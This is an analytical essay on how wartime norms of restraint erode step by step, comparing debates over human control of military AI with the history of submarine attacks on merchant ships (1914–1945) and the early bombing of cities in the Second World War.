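# How wartime limits on military AI erode step by step, and what this means for waiting on a warning shot

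## What counts as a norm of restraint, and as its erosion

A norm of restraint is a shared expectation, written or unwritten, that armed forces will forgo a usable means or method of war, or use it only within limits. The norm against using poison gas is one example. Since the mid-2010s, governments have debated a newer norm that people should keep control over decisions to use lethal force. Most governments that have spoken on the subject accept it in general terms. Meanwhile, armed forces have handed more of the work of finding and choosing targets to software, and scholars disagree about how this affects the norm.

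An army might begin with officers who find and choose every target themselves. Its drones then collect more video than the officers can watch, so a program lists possible targets and the officers pick from the list. The enemy learns to move quickly, so the program picks the targets and an officer approves them. Missiles start to arrive with a few seconds' notice, so the program fires unless an officer objects in time. Then the enemy jams the radio link, and the army lets the weapon finish its attack alone. Each step has a defensible reason and changes the previous arrangement only slightly, so it is unclear when anyone would have sounded the alarm.

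The steps are plausible because they match five levels of human supervision set out by the roboticist Noel Sharkey. In *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (2018), the political scientists Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss use these levels to show how much the words "human control" can cover, and they expect the phrase's real content to emerge in practice. One answer to the question is that an accident would raise the alarm by itself. It would be a warning shot: a harmful but survivable event whose cause is clear enough to persuade decision-makers to act before something worse happens. But in the invented army, a mistake at the fourth step might just as easily persuade people to buy better software.

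### Expectations, laws and the duties of an attacker

In the study of international relations, a norm is a standard of appropriate behaviour that the members of a group share. Lesch and Marxsen (2023), in *Norm Contestation in the Law Against War*, say that norms guide what states do and give others a standard for judging what they did. Because a norm is shared, no single government can create or abolish it alone. Calling something a norm does not imply approval of it. In an interview with Ruigrok (2026), *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, Bode gives the example of slavery, which was once normal and in that sense a norm.

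Scholars disagree about which norms count as legal. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, counts everything from binding treaties to voluntary political declarations, and keeps "social norm" for understandings that are mostly implicit and seldom discussed. Sweijs and Romansky (2024), in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, hold that a social norm becomes legal only when states codify it in law. The narrower definition of a legal norm is more useful here, because so much of what governments have written about human control is declarations and lists of principles. In this report, a legal rule is therefore a binding rule, found either in a treaty or in customary law, which forms when states generally follow a practice and believe that the law obliges them to.

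International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, sets the binding rules on choosing targets. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian property, and to aim only at what is military. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires the attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and tactics that spare civilians, and to call off the attack if the target proves to be wrong.

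None of these duties specifies a minimum amount of human thought. It can be hard to tell whether an armed man is a fighter, or whether a truck is carrying ammunition or furniture, and "everything feasible" might mean studying the drone footage for an hour or for half a minute. What a commander regards as feasible depends on training, habit and what other commanders do, so a social norm fills in the legal rule. The amount of checking people expect can therefore shrink without any change to the text of the law.

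### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" became common in the 2010s debate about autonomous weapons. It stands for the demand that a person understand, judge and be able to stop a use of force, and not just approve it formally, for example by pressing a button because a light has come on. Much of the debate has taken place among the members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), who decide by consensus and have discussed the subject since 2014. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes set out the idea at length in a briefing paper that the disarmament group Article 36 published for the April 2016 talks.

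Governments and expert groups also use wordings other than "meaningful human control". Since 2012, the US Defense Department has required weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. In 2019, the CCW's expert group referred to the quality of "human-machine interaction". A call to action from a 2023 summit on military AI in The Hague uses "human oversight", and an American political declaration of the same year calls for senior officials to "effectively and appropriately oversee" the development and deployment of military AI. Amoroso and Tamburrini observe in *Toward a normative model of meaningful human control over weapons systems* that most delegations at the CCW talks stressed human control, including many that had not endorsed the phrase "meaningful human control". Bode finds general agreement on the principle but very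 little clarity about its substance.

These formulas differ in what they require. "Appropriate" sets no minimum, so a commander could conclude that some kinds of engagement need no judgment at the moment of firing. Senior officials can oversee a system's development years before anyone fires it. "Meaningful control" sounds the strictest, but its supporters never settled how much understanding or time it requires.

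Engineers and diplomats often describe human control of a weapon in terms of a loop. A person *in the loop* must act before the weapon can fire. A person *on the loop* watches and can override the machine. If the person is *out of the loop*, the machine proceeds alone. These terms are convenient but rather crude, since people also make decisions when they program a weapon or choose where to send it. The terms also don't indicate how well a person can supervise the machine. Bode told Ruigrok that operators of air defence systems sometimes have as little as ten seconds to accept or refuse a target, which is hardly enough time to check it independently.

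People want a human involved in these decisions for different reasons. Bode collects several from the international debate: to keep somebody accountable, to correct the system's errors, to act as a fail-safe in an emergency, to slow the decision down, and to protect human dignity. An operator with ten seconds and a veto gives investigators somebody to blame and may work as a fail-safe, but cannot slow the decision down. So when a government points to the human in its system, that person may serve only one of these purposes.

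The vagueness has been useful because it allowed states with very different arsenals to support the same principle. A government whose officers choose from a list can sign the same declaration in good faith as one whose officers have a few seconds to object. But the vagueness also lets a government move from the first arrangement to the second without withdrawing its signature or explaining the change.

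However, a smaller role for the operator at the moment of attack counts as erosion only where no equivalent control has taken its place. Wood, an ethicist at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that armed forces may permissibly use weapons that select and engage targets without human input or oversight at that moment, provided that people have fixed the operational limits and targeting parameters beforehand. Responsibility and control then remain clear. A commander who confines a weapon to an empty stretch of sea for one hour, and to one class of warship, may well control it better than a tired operator who approves a stream of suggestions. Wood is arguing about what could be permissible, not about how often armed forces set limits that tight.

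### Recommending a target and attacking one

Two kinds of system come up often in this debate, and they raise different problems. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets for a person to approve. The CCW talks have centred on autonomous weapons. Decision-support systems are used earlier, when analysts sort surveillance data and planners weigh courses of action, and a person still formally decides whether to attack.

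In practice, there can be little difference between a program that proposes targets and one that fires on them. Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and it grows under time pressure. If an officer approves every target that a program proposes, the results are much the same as if the program had fired, even though the officer signed off on each attack. Bode thinks that decision-support systems may affect human control more deeply than weapons do, because an armed force can use several of them at different stages, so the person at the end judges a case that software has largely assembled. This is a plausible inference from how such systems work and from reporting on a few wars, but outsiders can rarely find out how often officers overrule the software.

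Outsiders also struggle to tell which kind of system a weapon is. The SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun used on the border with North Korea, has heat and motion sensors and an automatic firing system, so in theory it could detect and shoot a person unaided. Bode and Huelss could not determine how easily its operators could switch it to that mode.

### When a broken rule is a weakened rule

Norm erosion is a lasting decline in what people take a norm to require, or in how far they obey it. A single violation, even a terrible one, is not enough. In 1970 the lawyer Thomas Franck asked who had killed Article 2(4), the UN Charter's ban on the use of force between states. Commentators have pronounced the ban dead after successive invasions, most recently Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Lesch and Marxsen doubt that it died in any of these cases. States that break the ban usually claim an exception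 such as self-defence, which concedes that the rule exists. Condemnation by other states can make the rule stronger.

Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann of the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt offer the most useful test in *Things We Lost in the Fire* (2013). They consider a norm stable as long as compliance stays fairly high and the parties still call breaches breaches. It is eroding when breaches become widespread and the parties no longer describe them that way. Their example is the ban on torture. If the United States violates the ban and defends its conduct as an exception, or other governments condemn it, the ban may survive or even grow stronger. Constant violation would still destroy it eventually, because people would stop trusting that the obligation is shared.

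They then divide disputes about norms into two types. In a dispute over application, everyone accepts the norm but disagrees about whether it covers a particular case and what it requires there. In a dispute over validity, someone denies that the norm should be obeyed at all. Disputes over application are routine, since no drafter can foresee every situation, and they often make a norm clearer. After Cyclone Nargis struck Myanmar in 2008 and its military rulers refused foreign aid, the French foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, invoked the "responsibility to protect", the principle that outside states must step in when a government fails to shield its people from mass atrocities. Other governments refused to extend the principle to natural disasters, which made its limits clearer.

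The ban on commercial whaling followed the opposite course. Members of the International Whaling Commission adopted a moratorium in 1982, and commercial whaling had stopped by the end of that decade. The argument later shifted from exceptions and quotas to whether there should be a ban at all. Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling.

Zimmermann, Deitelhoff, Lesch and colleagues (2023), in *International Norm Disputes*, tested the idea on six cases, from privateering and the slave trade to torture and the International Criminal Court. Norms tended to weaken when challengers attacked their core claims, and to hold when the dispute was about their application and did not become permanent. This is decent support, but the set of cases is small and none is about a weapon. The two types of dispute can also be hard to separate. Simmons and Jo (2019), in *Measuring Norms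 and Normative Contestation*, judged the core norms of international criminal law robust, but saw hints of growing disputes over where they apply and took this as a possible sign of decay. Stimmer (2025), in *Alternate Endings of Norm Contestation*, separates the justification a state offers from the behaviour it claims the norm allows, because states can agree on one but not the other.

This scheme is hard to apply to human control. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann expect the most disputes over application where a norm is abstract and demands action, and the fewest where it is precise and only forbids something. The ban on lasers designed to blind people is an example of the latter. "Keep meaningful control" is abstract and demands constant effort, so even a healthy norm of this kind would produce continual argument about cases. Hardly any government attacks the principle, so someone who looked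 only for open attacks on its validity would conclude that the norm was healthy.

### Change that nobody debates

Bode and Huelss argue that norms arise from how armed forces design, test and use their equipment, usually with no public discussion, as well as from public debate between states. They think most research on norms has overlooked military practice and focused on how states establish norms through argument at conferences and in treaty negotiations. They distinguish fundamental norms, which concern what is morally right, from procedural norms, which concern what works well inside an organisation and include standards of speed and efficiency.

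The mechanism runs roughly as follows. Designers automate a task because people do it too slowly. Crews train on the new equipment, and the reduced human role becomes normal. Other armed forces buy or copy it. The arrangement is now a precedent, which later actors cite, copy or build on as a sign of what is acceptable. By the time diplomats ask how much human control is enough, armed forces are already operating with a certain level of it, and people have come to see the efficient way of doing the job as the right way. Landmines had a similar history, since they were used for decades before states negotiated conventions about them.

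Bode later sharpened the claim in *Contesting Use of Force Norms Through Technological Practices* (2023), arguing that operational and often hidden practices can "silently erode" the normative order from below. They can do so without becoming customary law, since they are neither uniform nor accompanied by a stated belief that the law permits them. Her 2025 paper adds that states came to accept a reduced form of control as adequate step by step, over decades, without anyone intending that result.

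One reason for caution is that the evidence is limited. Armed forces keep most of the relevant practice secret, and Bode's team works from manufacturers' brochures, press releases, interviews and informal conversations with officials. These sources can show that many states own similar machines and use them in similar ways, but they are much weaker evidence of a norm, which is a shared expectation about what is acceptable.

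The other, more important reason is chronological. Armed forces began automating air defence in the 1960s, but the demand for meaningful human control dates from the 2010s. Practice cannot have worn down a standard that nobody had yet stated, though it may have set the standard low from the start. Bode could answer that people had always expected human control but left it unspoken because no machine had challenged it, and she does hold that human control has an implicit basis in the law on accountability. That answer seems right about the basic idea that people decide whom to kill, but doubtful about any particular amount of checking. The safer reading is that air defence set a low standard for one task, shooting down fast incoming objects. Erosion would mean that this standard had spread to tasks for which armed forces used to expect more human control, such as attacks on people in places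 where civilians live.

### Five signs to check

Some scholars measure a norm's strength by its legal standing, others by compliance, and others by how far states agree in what they say about it. Lesch and Zimmermann (2025), in *Theories of norm strength and erosion in international relations*, report that the choice of measure has often led to opposite conclusions about whether a norm is strong or weak. It is better to check several measures and note where they disagree. Five can be observed, at least in part, in every conflict with a decent historical record.

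| Sign | The norm is holding if | The norm is eroding if |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | most forces that could break it do not | breaches spread and continue |
| Justification offered | violators deny the act or plead an exception | violators call the act normal, or the norm obsolete |
| Reaction of others | other states and the public call it a breach | they stay silent, or do the same |
| Wording of the rule | the text stays the same or becomes stricter | officials loosen it, or read it more loosely |
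| Penalty | violators pay a price in court, trade, reputation or retaliation | they pay nothing |

Compliance is the most obvious sign of a norm, but a poor one to use alone. A state may obey a norm because it has no use for the weapon. Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, reject the idea that compliance shows how strong a norm is, and find that norms apparently in decline are often being replaced or modified. Compliance with a norm of human control is also hard to observe, because it depends partly on what the operator is thinking. A log can record that somebody approved a strike after nine seconds, but not whether that person thought about it.

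A state accused of breaking a norm leaves it standing if it replies "we did not do it" or "they did it first". The reply "the rule does not cover this" is more ambiguous, and Sweijs and Romansky warn that states sometimes interpret norms as broadly as possible to excuse behaviour at the margin. One such claim may clarify a rule, but a long series of them, each excusing more conduct, can leave the rule prohibiting almost nothing.

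Deitelhoff and Zimmermann hold that a norm begins to erode when people stop seeing violations of it as violations, so on their account the reactions of others should be the most important evidence. Silence is still hard to interpret, because governments may say nothing out of approval, loyalty to an ally, or ignorance of what happened. Penalties are rare in international politics even when a norm is strong, so their absence proves little. If violators used to be penalized and no longer are, that would be much stronger evidence of erosion.

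The invented army's government never breaks a written rule or changes its wording, and it never has to justify itself because nobody complains. An observer who compared each step with the one before would record no erosion. This error, known as a shifting baseline, comes from judging each change against the latest practice instead of the original rule. Comparing the last step with the first would show the erosion. Each of the five signs therefore needs a fixed and dated starting point, which for older weapons is usually the text that governments had signed before the war began.

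## Submarine attacks on merchant ships, 1914 to 1945

Navies had settled how to treat merchant ships before they had any useful submarines. Under the *prize rules*, a warship could stop an enemy merchant ship, search it, and then capture or sink it. As Karau (2023) explains in *Submarines and Submarine Warfare*, the captain first had to establish that the ship carried contraband (roughly, goods of military use) and make proper provision for the crew's survival. Neutral ships had more protection. In a note of February 1915, reproduced in Teaching American History's *Strict Accountability* (1915), the US government held that a country at war, unless enforcing a blockade, could do no more than visit and search neutral ships on the high seas.

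The rules suited cruisers, which had heavy guns, large crews and room for prisoners. A submarine had few men to spare for a captured ship and hardly any space for survivors. Its main advantage was being hard to see, which it lost when it surfaced to stop a ship. British countermeasures in the First World War made surfacing even more dangerous. The British put deck guns on merchant ships, and early German submarines were so lightly armed that even a few such guns could outmatch them. The British also sent out Q-ships, which looked like ordinary merchant ships but carried hidden guns, and flew neutral flags on British ships. A German captain who obeyed the rules therefore put his own crew at serious risk.

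### The war zone and the Lusitania

Germany began the war with 28 submarines, which it intended to use against British warships. In the opening months, the submarines generally followed the prize rules when they met merchant ships, according to Sanger's *A Brief History of Submarines, Part 3*. Britain declared the whole North Sea a military zone in November 1914, as WWI Today notes, and was cutting off Germany's overseas trade.

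The German Admiralty Declaration of 4 February 1915 made the waters around Great Britain and Ireland a war zone. The navy said that from 18 February it would destroy every enemy merchant ship found there, and that it could not always avoid danger to crews and passengers. It warned that neutral ships would also be at risk, because Britain had ordered its merchant ships to misuse neutral flags.

The German government explained its reasons in a note of 16 February, which the American ambassador in Berlin, James Gerard, cabled to Washington. The government called the war zone an act of self-defence against a blockade that it said was meant to starve German civilians. It complained that neutral countries tolerated the blockade while American manufacturers sold arms to Germany's enemies. It also argued that searching ships had become impossible in most cases, because a ship under a neutral flag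 might be a British one with guns and orders to resist. The complaint about food had substance. *Total Rhetoric, Limited War* cites a German Health Office figure of 730,000 deaths from the blockade.

Germany did not deny that the prize rules existed. It said it had obeyed the law of the sea until then, even against its military interests, and offered to reconsider if the United States could get all sides to observe the Declaration of London, a 1909 code of naval law. It presented the new practice as a reprisal, a breach that answers another side's breach and is meant to end when that breach ends.

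On 7 May 1915 the submarine U-20 torpedoed the British passenger liner Lusitania without warning. Nearly 1,200 people died, including 128 Americans according to Timewise Traveller's *The War at Sea*. The attack was an unusually clear warning shot. It was a single act with an obvious culprit, most of the victims were civilians, and it angered the most powerful neutral country in the world. The American government refused to argue over the details of the case in its second protest note, a draft of which appears in the U.S. State Department's *Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States*. It held that sinking a passenger ship involved "principles of humanity" that outweighed any special circumstances.

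### What American pressure achieved

The Germans responded by trying to exempt passenger liners and hospital ships, but in August 1915 a submarine sank another liner, the Arabic. Gerard, the U.S. ambassador, heard that the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had won the resulting argument with the navy minister, Alfred von Tirpitz. Gerard still predicted, in a telegram the State Department later published, that attacks on freight ships would continue.

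On 1 September the German ambassador in Washington, Johann von Bernstorff, promised that German submarines would warn liners and secure the lives of non-combatants before sinking them, unless the liners fled or resisted. This became known as the Arabic pledge. According to Mental Floss' *Germany Backs Down, Spy Scandals Erupt*, Bernstorff spoke before Berlin had formally approved the promise, and three days later U-20 sank the liner Hesperian without warning, killing 32 people. On 18 September the government suspended the campaign, and it then moved submarines to the Mediterranean, where few Americans sailed.

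The pledge was a real concession, but its terms reflected American interests more than the prize rules. Under those rules, a British stoker on a freighter had the same right to a warning as a passenger on the Lusitania, but the pledge did not cover him.

The dispute then reopened over armed merchant ships. Early in 1916 the United States proposed that merchant ships give up their guns in exchange for submarines following the rules. The Allied governments declined in replies that the U.S. State Department's *Neutral rights* dates to 23 March, but Germany had already begun a second campaign on 1 March with 52 operational submarines. 1914-1918-online's *Submarines and Prize Law* records that German naval leaders used the arming of merchant ships to justify the campaign, and that submarine captains had orders to spare passenger liners. On 24 March a German submarine torpedoed the Sussex, a passenger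 ferry in the English Channel, and injured several Americans.

President Woodrow Wilson threatened on 18 April to break off diplomatic relations with Germany. Six days later the German government ordered its navy back to the prize rules, and on 4 May it made the wider promise known as the Sussex pledge. According to a U.S. State Department memorandum comparing the old and new orders, the new ones dropped an exception for enemy freight ships in the war zone. Submarines were now to give warning and save lives both inside and outside the zone.

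Germany made the promise on the condition that the United States make Britain respect neutral rights in its blockade, and reserved "complete liberty" of action if it did not, according to a cable printed in New Zealand under the heading *German-American Relations*. The American government accepted the assurances "as unconditional", in the words of a U.S. State Department heading, so each government could claim a different agreement.

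The pledge worked fairly well for about nine months. In October 1916 the submarine U-53 called at Newport, Rhode Island, and then sank several merchant ships within sight of the American coast. The Strategist's *100 years after the Great War arrived on America's doorstep* (2016) reports that the submarine's captain followed the stop-and-search rules and let passengers and crews leave first, and that nobody died. So submarines could obey the rule in favourable conditions, but few places were as safe for a surfaced submarine as the coast of a neutral country.

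### Why the restraint ended in 1917

By the winter of 1916–17 the potato crop had failed in Germany and the war showed no sign of ending. The navy now had more than 100 submarines. Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff calculated that if they sank 600,000 tons of shipping a month for six months, Britain would be unable to import enough food and would have to surrender. Bethmann Hollweg, who had prevailed in 1915, dropped his opposition. On 1 February 1917 Germany resumed unrestricted submarine warfare, attacking merchant ships without warning.

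Karau's monthly figures average about 636,000 tons over the first six months, rising from 520,412 in February to a peak of 860,334 in April, so the navy met Holtzendorff's target. But Britain did not surrender. It organised its ships into convoys, and the United States declared war in April. Havern (2020), in *Ensuring the Lifeline to Victory*, calls the German reasoning a "flawed calculus".

The sinking of the Lusitania is mixed evidence on whether a shocking event can protect a limit. Within a year, the outrage and the threats that followed had led Germany, which had been attacking all enemy shipping, to promise to obey the full prize rules. This probably saved many lives. But the restraint depended on Germany's estimate that the harm from war with the United States would outweigh what its submarines could gain. Once hunger and a larger submarine fleet had changed that estimate, the memory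 of the Lusitania did little to preserve the restraint. American pressure had also left both of Germany's original complaints, about the blockade and armed merchant ships, unresolved.

The decision of 1917 was also deliberate rather than a result of drift. The German government knew which promise it was abandoning and who was likely to object. Nobody needed another warning to understand the issue. By Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's test, the norm itself survived the war fairly intact, since other governments called the sinkings a breach and Germany suffered severe consequences for them.

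### The rule of 1936

After the war the naval powers wrote the prize rules into treaties that applied them explicitly to submarines. They agreed on a text in Washington in 1922, revised it in the London Naval Treaty of 1930, and restated it in the London Protocol of 1936, which Germany also accepted. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship without first putting its passengers and crew in a place of safety. The ship's own boats counted as a place of safety only if the weather and the nearness of land or another vessel made them safe. The only exceptions were ships that persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search.

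The text was strict but had two gaps. The 1922 plan had included criminal prosecution of violators, but the 1930 treaty left this out, as defence lawyers later pointed out in an argument preserved by the Nuremberg Trials Project. The treaties also failed to ban guns on merchant ships, even though these guns were the main reason for disobeying the rules. Holwitt (2009), in *Execute Against Japan*, considers this omission decisive, because a submarine could hardly surface beside a ship that might sink it. Holwitt was a US submarine officer and probably has some sympathy for the captains, but the events of 1915 and 1916 support the point.

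### The Athenia and the German orders of 1939 and 1940

Germany entered the Second World War under orders to observe the Protocol. Hitler hoped to avoid a long conflict with Britain and to keep the United States out. *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro, 1994) links his caution to the memory of the earlier submarine campaign. The US entry into the war in 1917 was therefore still having some effect on German policy 22 years later.

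The restraint failed on 3 September 1939, the first evening of the war with Britain, when Fritz-Julius Lemp, the captain of U-30, sank the passenger liner Athenia about 250 miles northwest of Ireland, killing 112 people. Lemp said he had taken it for an armed auxiliary cruiser because it was zigzagging without lights. Legro finds that the ship was neither zigzagging nor unlit, but thinks it unlikely that Lemp meant to attack a liner. He puts much of the blame on the submarine service's aggressive habits.

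Germany denied responsibility, and its propaganda accused Winston Churchill of having sunk the ship. Erich Raeder, the navy's commander, said that Hitler ordered officials to maintain the denial after U-30 had returned and the facts were known, according to the Nuremberg verdict on him reproduced in TracesOfWar's *Verdict Erich Raeder*. By denying the sinking, Germany implicitly conceded that it was wrong, but the sinking still led both sides to escalate. The British took it as deliberate and introduced defensive measures, which German submariners then cited when they asked for looser orders.

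The loosening took about four and a half months. The International Military Tribunal, the Allied court that tried the main German leaders at Nuremberg, set out most of the steps in its judgment on Karl Dönitz, who commanded the submarines:

| Date | German order or announcement |
|---|---|
| Early in the war | Attack merchant ships in convoy, and those that refuse to stop or that use their radio on sighting a submarine |
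| 21 September 1939 | Attack all ships, including neutrals, that sail without lights at night in the English Channel |
| 17 October 1939 | Attack all enemy merchant ships without warning |
| 24 November 1939 | Warn neutral countries that their ships are no longer safe around the British Isles and the French coast |
| December 1939 | Do not rescue the crews and passengers of ships that submarines have attacked |
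| 1 January 1940 | Attack all Greek merchant ships in a zone around the British Isles, and ships of every nationality in part of the Bristol Channel |
| 6 January 1940 | Use weapons without restriction against all ships in a defined area of the North Sea |
| 18 January 1940 | Sink without warning all ships near enemy coasts where the navy can pretend that mines did it, except American, Italian, Japanese and Soviet ships |

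The December entry is War Order No. 154. Nuremberg Media's *Court Presented With Order Banning U Boats to Save Sunken Ship Crews* (2021) describes the prosecution reading it out in court.

This sequence comes much closer to step-by-step erosion than the events of 1915 to 1917 do. The first order relied on an arguable reading of the Protocol, under which a ship that radios a submarine's position is helping to hunt it, and a ship under armed escort has in effect declared that it will resist. The order of 17 October widened the exception for ships that resisted to include ships that might resist. Britain was arming its merchant ships and had announced on 1 October that they were to ram submarines if possible, so the German navy presumed that any British ship would resist. By January the orders covered neutral ships that had done nothing except enter an area.

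Each order changed fairly little from the previous one, usually with a British action to explain the change, but the order of 18 January left almost nothing of the Protocol. Yet the instruction to pretend that mines had sunk the ships shows that the navy still expected blame. The order's four exceptions covered powerful countries that Germany did not want to provoke, and had no basis in the Protocol.

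The United States did much less to enforce the rule than it had in 1915. Its neutrality laws now kept American ships out of the war zone. This avoided another Lusitania, but it also meant that Washington would not defend its rights at sea as it had before. The German order of 1 January used the boundaries of the zone that the United States had closed to its own ships.

### The American order of 7 December 1941

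The United States went to war in 1917 over unrestricted submarine warfare, and its leaders spent much of the next two decades condemning it. But at 5:52 p.m. Eastern time on the day Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations, ordered his forces to "execute against Japan unrestricted air and submarine warfare". HistoryNet's *Execute Against Japan*, a review of Holwitt's book, gives the time and wording.

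Holwitt shows that naval officers had planned the order before the attack on Pearl Harbor. The navy had debated unrestricted attacks in the preceding months, and Doughty (2016) describes how the Naval War College and experienced submariners argued for them. Japan sank an unarmed American merchant ship, the Cynthia Olson, within minutes of the attack on Pearl Harbor, but officials in Washington probably did not know this when they issued their orders, so the campaign was not a reprisal. Holwitt also finds that the navy made the decision almost entirely without civilian leaders, and against the repeated public statements of the president and the State Department.

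The reason was strategic, since Japan depended on imports by sea. American doctrine before the war had forbidden submarines from even trying to stop and search a merchant ship sailing alone, in case it was armed. Japan ran few convoys until 1944, so submarines that followed this doctrine would have let much of its shipping pass. Holwitt concludes that the United States would eventually have adopted unrestricted warfare anyway. American submarines sank 1,113 Japanese merchant ships. Of the 122,000 sailors in Japan's prewar merchant marine, 27,000 died in the war, and the loss of imported food contributed to widespread malnutrition on land.

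The navy never changed its written rule. The first submarine to leave Pearl Harbor on patrol carried a letter authorising unrestricted warfare, which suggests that someone had recognised the legal problem. When the navy reissued its instructions on the law of war in April 1944, after more than two years of such attacks, they still required submarines to follow the 1930 treaty. An observer who relied on official texts would have concluded that the norm still held.

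The navy's rulebook did not fit the war being fought, so captains had to set their own limits. After sinking three Japanese fishing boats in three days with no survivors, Slade Cutter asked Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded the Pacific submarines, whether he should continue. Lockwood told him to let his conscience be his guide, and Cutter stopped. In January 1943 Dudley Morton, the most admired captain of the time, ordered his crew to fire on survivors of the troop transport Buyo Maru and their lifeboats. He wanted to keep enemy soldiers from reaching shore, but many of the men in the water were Indian prisoners of war. In all, 195 Indians and 87 Japanese died in the sinking and its aftermath, some by drowning or in fights with one another. Morton justified the shooting by comparing it with area bombing, which also killed civilians, and his superiors never censured him. Few captains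 followed his example, but the navy had given them no clear instruction not to.

### The Dönitz judgment and the rule after 1945

The judges at Nuremberg had to apply the Protocol to Dönitz after both sides had spent years ignoring it. They declined to convict him for attacks on British armed merchant ships, which had become part of the navy's warning network. But they held that he had broken the Protocol by ordering his crews to sink neutral ships in war zones, because the governments that signed it had known about the war zones of 1914–18 and made no exception for them.

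The defence argued that aircraft had made rescue impossible and that a captain must put his submarine's safety first. The International Military Tribunal accepted that this might be so but ruled that it was no excuse. A captain who could not rescue a ship's crew was not allowed to sink the ship and had to let it "pass harmless before his periscope". The judges found insufficient proof that Dönitz had deliberately ordered the killing of survivors, but they strongly censured his orders as ambiguous.

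The judges did not base Dönitz's sentence on the violations of submarine law they had found, because Britain and the United States had fought in similar ways. In May 1940 the British Admiralty had announced that its forces would sink all vessels at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the US Pacific Fleet, stated in written answers that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare from its first day in the war. Dönitz received ten years in prison on other grounds.

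The court declared the rule valid and explained exactly what it required, so lawyers can read the judgment as saving the rule. But the judgment also showed naval officers that a commander could break the rule throughout a world war and serve no prison time for it, provided that the other side had done the same. Nimitz said that the United States would probably fight this way again.

No government has replaced the Protocol. In 1994 a group of legal and naval experts restated it in the San Remo Manual, a non-binding guide to the law of war at sea, but they also listed many cases in which a merchant ship loses its protection. These include sailing in an enemy convoy, carrying military materials, and having any weapon that could damage a warship. Those exceptions would cover much of what the German navy did in autumn 1939, but not its attacks on neutrals in January 1940. Holwitt doubts that a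 modern submarine commander would give up concealment to search even an unarmed ship, and concludes that unrestricted warfare is "here to stay".

He is probably right about a war between major naval powers, but no navy has since fought a submarine campaign on that scale, so his prediction remains untested. The prize rules remained law, with wider exceptions. But sometime between October 1939 and December 1941, navies stopped obeying them when doing so meant a serious disadvantage. The United States, which had once enforced the rules, took the last step without publicly withdrawing its support for them.

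## The bombing of cities, 1939 to 1953

In 1939, a treaty set out what a submarine captain owed the crew of a merchant ship, but no treaty gave bomber crews such specific rules. The closest binding rule was Article 25 of the Hague Regulations on land warfare, which forbade the bombardment of undefended towns. Delegates had amended it in 1907 to cover attack from the air. *The dark legacy of Nuremberg* (von Bernstorff and Mensching, 2023) shows that lawyers never agreed on what made a town "defended". Some thought the presence of troops and defensive works was enough, while others required active resistance.

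A separate convention of 1907 let warships shell arms depots and factories useful to the enemy's forces, even in undefended ports. During the First World War, lawyers began to apply this exception to aircraft. Strategists then argued that bombing could weaken the enemy's industrial workforce, and some lawyers accommodated them by classing the workers' morale as a military objective. The term could therefore already be interpreted broadly when the Second World War began.

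There were several attempts between the wars to tighten the rules on bombing. In 1923 a commission of jurists from six countries drafted rules against bombing to terrorise civilians and against bombing towns far from the fighting on land, but no government adopted them. A League of Nations resolution of 1938 declared the intentional bombing of civilians illegal and required attackers to aim at identifiable military objectives and take care not to hit nearby civilians.

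On 1 September 1939, the day Germany invaded Poland, President Franklin Roosevelt asked five European governments to promise not to bomb civilians or unfortified cities, provided their opponents did the same. Hitler replied that he agreed unconditionally, but added the condition that enemy air forces follow the same rule. The next day Britain and France announced that their commanders had orders to attack only "strictly military objectives in the narrowest sense of the word", but they reserved the right to act as they saw fit if Germany did not observe the restrictions.

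Both sides also had practical reasons for restraint. Wrage's *Compliance with Aerial Bombing Norms* notes that the British feared losing American sympathy and even refrained from bombing German warships in dry dock because civilians might die. *The Road to Total War* (Sallagar, 1969), a study for the US Air Force that draws mainly on other historians' work, says that Hitler wanted to keep his bombers as a threat and hoped Britain would settle. British planners dreaded a sudden German "knockout blow" against their cities. For the first eight months of the war, British bombers dropped only leaflets on the German mainland.

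### Warsaw, Rotterdam and the Ruhr

The promises did little to protect Warsaw. German aircraft and artillery bombarded the city in September 1939. Germany could argue that Warsaw was a defended town under siege, because Polish troops were holding it. Britain did not respond by bombing German cities, and some in London still hoped that Hitler would follow a different code in the West.

The German bombing of Rotterdam on 14 May 1940 ended that hope. The German general besieging the city had asked for an air attack to help his troops, then tried to cancel it that day because he expected the Dutch to surrender. He had flares fired to warn the bombers off, but many crews missed or ignored them. Sallagar thinks that Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, was only too eager for the attack to go ahead. Sallagar puts the number of civilian dead at 980, but reports at the time put it at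 30,000, and the British Cabinet concluded that Hitler had abandoned all restraint.

On 15 May, after several days of debate, the Cabinet approved attacks on industrial targets in the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region. Almost a hundred bombers took off that night, with negligible results. Crews could now bomb targets "as closely related as possible" to purely military ones. Sallagar thinks Britain would have begun such raids sooner or later, because France was collapsing and bombers were the main means of striking at Germany. But he also considers this the last clear line British leaders crossed. They crossed it on false information, believing they could stop the escalation whenever they chose.

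### Accident and reprisal over London

Hitler took the Ruhr raids calmly. When Göring demanded revenge, Hitler replied that somebody on the British side had probably lost his head. On the night of 24 August 1940, German crews bombed London by accident. British bombers attacked Berlin the following night, and on 7 September Germany began its sustained assault on London, which Hitler presented as retaliation.

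The accident explains the timing of the assault better than its cause. In Sallagar's account, Hitler had threatened an invasion that he thought too risky to carry out, and the spectacular bombing of London let him abandon the plan without humiliation. He would probably have escalated even without the accident. The British had expected a limited reprisal to bring a limited reply, but their raids on Berlin gave Hitler a pretext for a much larger attack.

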